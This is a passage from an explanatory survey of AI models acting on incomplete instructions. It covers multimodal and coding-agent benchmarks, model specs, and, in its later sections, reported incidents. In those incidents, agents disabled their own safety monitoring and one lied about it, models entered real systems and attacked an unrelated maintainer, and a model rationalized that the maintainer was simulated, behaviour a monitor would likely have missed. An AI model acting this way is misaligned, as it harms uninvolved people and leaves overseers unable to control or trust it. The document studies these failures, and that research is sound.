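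ODU-Bench shows the losses more directly, because it sorts the key points by where the evidence came from. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 only a transcript of the scene, with no sound or pictures. These are the percentages of key points that it and two models with full access recovered:

| Source of the evidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seed 2.0 Lite | GPT-5.4, transcript only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | 82.9 | 76.0 | 78.9 |
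| Earlier conversation | 42.1 | 62.3 | 58.7 |
| Other evidence from sound | 47.2 | 46.5 | 33.6 |
| Picture | 48.6 | 54.7 | 20.3 |

The transcript was about as good as the recording for the request itself, but worse for other sounds and much worse for the picture. GPT-5.4 could still infer some of what it couldn't see or hear, since people often mention their surroundings. It is also a different model from the others, so the missing audio and video don't explain all of the differences.

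The designer of a voice assistant could give the model both a transcript and the audio. The transcript would make the words easy to process, and the model could still use the speaker's voice, although it might rely on the text and ignore everything else.

### Generated scenes and an AI evaluator

The scenes in O-IN-Bench are scripted, so the clues are probably clearer than in real life. The instructor mentions the tilted board shortly before the user asks about it. In a real class, the instructor might have mentioned it ten minutes earlier, or shown the students what to do without saying anything.

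Another benchmark, ODU-Bench, gives some idea of how well results on generated video predict results on real recordings. It contains 1,801 generated scenes and 277 recorded by actors. On Chinese scenes with video, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.9% on the generated ones and 74.2% on the recordings, while the score of the open model Qwen3-Omni-Thinking fell from 61.3% to 53.6%. The transcription score of another open model, Ming-Flash-Omni 2.0, fell from 89.5% to 62.3%. Generated speech may therefore make weaker models look better than they are. Because the actors worked from scripts, the comparison tests real voices and rooms but not spontaneous conversation.

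*OmniVChat* (He, Chu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can rank differently on generated dialogues and human recordings. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the best released model on the generated dialogues, with 0.667 out of 1, but it scored 0.509 on the recordings, where Gemini 3.7 Flash led with 0.575. The recordings covered a narrower set of tasks, which could explain part of the change. Training on generated dialogues raised Qwen3-Omni-Instruct's score on the recordings from 0.402 to 0.632, although the training included none of the recordings.

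The evaluator is another source of uncertainty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored the O-IN-Bench replies from the text of the request and a written description of the scene rather than from the video. In other work, Selvakumar and colleagues compared their evaluator with experts on 300 answers and found almost as much agreement as the experts had with each other. Chen and colleagues rescored their three models' outputs with three evaluators, which moved each model's result by about three to four points but did not change their ranking.

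The main text of the O-IN-Bench paper doesn't report a check against human raters or a score for people on the same clips. The best score for meeting several people's needs, 25.9, is therefore hard to interpret, since some of those needs may be difficult for anyone to reconcile. The evaluator also depends on the written description being complete. If the description left out the instructor's remark, a reply telling the painter to lay the board flat could look like good advice.

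## Software agents that act on incomplete instructions

A *software agent* is a model that carries out tasks with tools, for example by editing files, running programs or filling in web forms. If its instructions leave something out and it guesses wrong, it may change a file, an account or someone else's system before the user notices. By contrast, when a video-call assistant misunderstands a request, it gives bad advice that the user can ignore.

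Unlike image generators, agents can look up missing information. An agent can search the code to find a bug, but only the user can tell it what the program was meant to do. The agent therefore has to work out which missing details it can find itself and which it needs to get from the user.

### Coding tasks with details removed

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested agents on 500 issues (problem reports) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. Each issue comes with tests that a correct fix must pass, and human annotators had already confirmed that it contains enough information to solve the problem. GPT-4o condensed each issue into a short summary that kept the general problem but dropped the details needed to fix it. For example, one summary mentions that a method fails on a certain kind of input but doesn't name the method.

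The agents worked under three conditions:

- *Full*: The agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it, and couldn't ask questions.
- *Hidden*: The agent received only the summary and couldn't ask questions.
- *Interaction*: The agent received the summary and had to question a simulated user, played by GPT-4o. The user had the full issue, the discussion and the names of the files to change.

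All six models fixed significantly more issues when they could ask questions than when they had only the summary, with gains of up to 74%. None did as well as it did with the full issue. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full issue, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%.

The paper also describes the 80% as a share of the performance gap, which would be a stronger result. If an agent fixes 50% of issues with full information, 30% with the summary and 40% after asking, it has reached 80% of its full-information performance but closed only half the gap. The figure for Sonnet 4 is also uncertain because one passage gives its score after asking as 41.8%, while a breakdown of the same condition works out at about 62%.

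Some agents solved issues from the summary alone by guessing correctly. In a task about two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder recalled internet standards and assumed that the program's cutoff year was the problem, which happened to be right. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also suspect that some of the fixes were in the models' training data.

The summaries leave out more detail than most incomplete issues that people write, which tend to include more error messages and code snippets. The researchers couldn't use real incomplete issues because those have no complete version to compare with.

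### When agents ask

In the Interaction condition, the prompt told the agent that the user was holding back useful details. A second experiment tested whether agents could detect missing details without being told. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, and could ask questions. A neutral prompt invited questions if anything was unclear, while a stronger one told the agent that its success depended on having all the details.

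| Model | Neutral: failed to ask about a summary | Neutral: asked about a full issue | Strong: failed to ask about a summary | Strong: asked about a full issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

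Only Sonnet 4 was good at judging when to ask under the strong prompt. Llama asked about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen never asked. DeepSeek asked less when encouraged to ask. Even Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44% of the summaries under the neutral prompt, so in ordinary use it would lose much of the benefit measured in the first experiment.

In the test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues counted only questions asked in the first three turns, because agents that don't ask early rarely recover later. The Sonnet models tended to explore the code before asking, so some of their recorded failures to ask may be cases where they asked after the third turn.

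Exploring first also led to better questions. Sonnet 4 got almost as much information from an average of four questions as Qwen did from six. On the issue with the unnamed method, Sonnet 3.5 asked which method was failing, and the user could name it. DeepSeek often asked about details of the code that a user wouldn't know, while Llama asked vague questions, such as whether any workarounds existed. When Qwen asked which files to change, it still tended to search the code for them again.

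All these models are now old, and the simulated user was probably more cooperative than a real one. *SWE-Clar* (2026) updates the test with nine newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. They question a simulated client before building a program from scratch, and a second model reviews the client's replies. The benchmark gives one score for how well an agent established the requirements and another for whether its program passes every test, which distinguishes agents that misunderstood the client from those that understood but wrote bad code.

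### Right answers from lucky guesses

*Computer-use agents* operate websites and apps, usually by viewing screenshots and then clicking or typing. *AmbiBench* (2026) gave phone agents instructions at four levels of clarity. AutoGLM completed 65.2% of tasks with detailed instructions and none with ambiguous ones. Fairy, a weaker agent that could ask the user questions, completed 26.2% of tasks with incomplete instructions. Some agents finished no tasks but still scored well on measures of partial success because they had guessed some of the requirements from general knowledge.

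An agent can also finish a task correctly without knowing what the user meant. In *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents use a website on behalf of someone whose surroundings they see in first-person video frames. The researchers reviewed successful runs on 28 tasks that called for clarification and checked what each agent knew when it chose an item. The three models with the most successes had 64 successful runs, and in 55 of them the agent chose while at least two items were still plausible. The user's answer had already settled which item to choose in only three of the 64.

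These agents succeeded in 76% of their runs, more than they would have by guessing blindly between two equally likely items. The intended item may often have been the more obvious one, or the agents may have noticed cues that the reviewers missed. Either way, a score based only on the final result counts a correct guess as a full success. That would be misleading for a shopping agent whose next customer wants the less obvious item.

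*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) looks at what happens when such guesses go wrong. It covers 69 kinds of tasks in DevOps, the work of running and maintaining software systems. For each kind, the researchers kept the system and the safe action the same while varying how clear the goal was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They tested five setups using the coding tools OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex.

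Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake could do a lot of damage only weakly affected their behavior. Suppose an agent is told to clear "the old database" and there are two candidates. It should be much more willing to ask if one of them holds customer records than if both hold test data. But it would first have to notice that there are two, and an agent that settles on the first one it finds has no reason to consider the stakes.

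### What developers' rules say about silence

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI revised its version, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that besides interpreting specific instructions, models should use good judgment in situations the instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people want.

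OpenAI's Model Spec includes a *chain of command*, which determines which instructions apply when those from OpenAI, developers and users conflict. According to *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it also covers underspecified instructions. OpenAI expects agents to fill in details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects.

Anthropic's approach in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is that Claude should read instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally" and pay attention to underlying goals and unstated standards. If instructions from the business deploying Claude don't cover a situation, Claude should lean toward helping within the spirit of those instructions. On long tasks, it should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, such as making choices that are easy to reverse. The best time to stop and check with a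 person is just before a destructive action.

An agent following either document should hesitate before deleting one of two databases. The documents differ more in the basis they give for interpreting instructions. OpenAI's starts from what the people with authority over the model intended, within boundaries that OpenAI sets, while Anthropic's relies more on the model's own values. Anthropic's *Claude new constitution* explains that the company sometimes gives Claude more specific guidelines but wants it to recognize the deeper intention behind them, which is for Claude to behave safely and ethically. The October revision organizes OpenAI's document around values, which brings it somewhat closer to Anthropic's, though faithfulness to human intent is still its foundation.

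Neither document can list every limit that a user would take for granted, so the accompanying examples and tests matter a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new Spec much like the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that several considerations already settle the answer in many of the new examples, so those examples give little guidance on hard cases.

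The forum post *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* finds a similar weakness in OpenAI's public tests, none of which covers the Spec's clauses on controlling side effects or confirming before an irreversible action. OpenAI says it uses internal tests for agents. In the post's example of a hard case, a user asks an agent to prepare a software release but not publish it, and the project's own instructions end with the command to publish.

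### Instructions read as permission

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in October in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. One agent then falsely told the user it hadn't.

Nobody had intended the instructions to cover monitoring. In one case, the agent applied an instruction from an earlier search to a later repair. People normally limit an instruction to the job it was given for, as Grice's maxim of relevance would suggest. For example, a person told not to phone anyone while looking through old letters would still call the fire brigade if the house caught fire.

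These agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, so they could have asked. OpenAI suggests the behavior may be "benign" over-persistence but says it has no satisfying explanation yet.

Observers often disagree about whether to blame the instructions or the model for such incidents. After OpenAI models hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing, two security experts argued that the models had done what they were asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* replies that later reports of agents resisting internal controls make this harder to believe, though it's unclear whether those incidents were linked.

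In other cases, testers had given the model false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, in which Claude models entered real companies' systems after being told they were in a simulation. Anthropic still judged the behavior misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### Missing a limit or ignoring it

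The dispute matters because Christiano defines alignment by motive. Under his definition, the assistant that buys apples without knowing that H prefers oranges is still aligned, but one that knows this and buys apples because they are nearer is not, even though both buy the same fruit.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) uses a definition based on behavior, namely whether a model reliably acts as intended, including respecting the limits it has been given. This definition is easier to check, but both shopping trips count as failures under it.

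One way to tell them apart is to mention the oranges before the next trip. If the assistant then buys oranges, it only lacked information. The coding experiment made this comparison by giving agents either a summary or the full issue, and the missing details explained much of their failure. UK AISI, a government research body, made a similar comparison after a more serious incident.

During a UK AISI security test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the maintainer of a real software project who had nothing to do with the test. It caused no real-world harm, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs.

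Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to see whether better information would have prevented it. On long tasks, an agent works from a summary of its earlier steps. The researchers added as many as 16 pieces of information to this summary that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of its task.

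After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions, so missing information can't explain the behavior.

When the researchers also added a section saying not to attack, the model attacked in three of 25 runs. They rightly find those three runs concerning, but the other 22 show that an explicit ban usually worked where facts that made the same limit obvious had not. The model seems to have treated anything that wasn't forbidden as allowed, although Anthropic wrote in its document that the model should respect the spirit of its instructions.

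It is less clear that the model knew about the limit while it was working, because a long technical task may not draw attention to the maintainer the way a direct question does. Among the runs in which the tested models attacked, between 11% and 57% included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, depending on the model. In the other runs, the model may have failed to apply something it would have said if asked, much as some audio models detect a speaker's tone but respond only to the words.

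Mythos 5 also often claimed, for poor reasons, that the maintainer was simulated. It noticed a file of instructions for AI coding tools in the project and concluded that the maintainer was an AI. A human who uses such tools would have the same file, so it was only weak evidence. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made it acceptable to continue.

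Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think training that rewards finishing tasks may cause it, though they have only indirect evidence. It is more like an assistant who notices that the apples are nearer and then convinces himself that H prefers them, which doesn't fit neatly into either of the shopping examples.

Six of the seven models in the replay often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

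The researchers also ran 100 other simulated scenarios to see how common such attacks were. Mythos 5 attempted to complete one in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six models in 8% or less. A low rate doesn't always mean that a model respected the limit. GPT-5.5 never attempted to complete an attack, but it mainly cited practical obstacles. Opus 5.5 also had a rate of zero and mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. But Opus 5.5 and other recent Claude models often suspected that they were in an alignment test, so they might behave differently elsewhere.

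*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a public list, scores how far an agent knowingly exceeded its intended scope and, separately, whether it tried to deceive anyone. Twenty-five incidents have elements of both. Concealment is useful evidence that an agent knew it was exceeding its scope, because an agent that hides an action has probably recognized that someone would object to it. A false statement alone is weaker evidence, since models also make mistakes when they report their own work.

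If an agent missed a limit, clearer instructions or a well-chosen question can help. If it ignored one, developers need to change its training or restrict what it can do. Restrictions work in both cases, because an agent without publishing access can't publish a release, whether it missed the instruction not to or ignored it. Monitoring is less dependable when a model rationalizes its actions. Järviniemi and colleagues report that one of Anthropic's own monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior in a similar incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.
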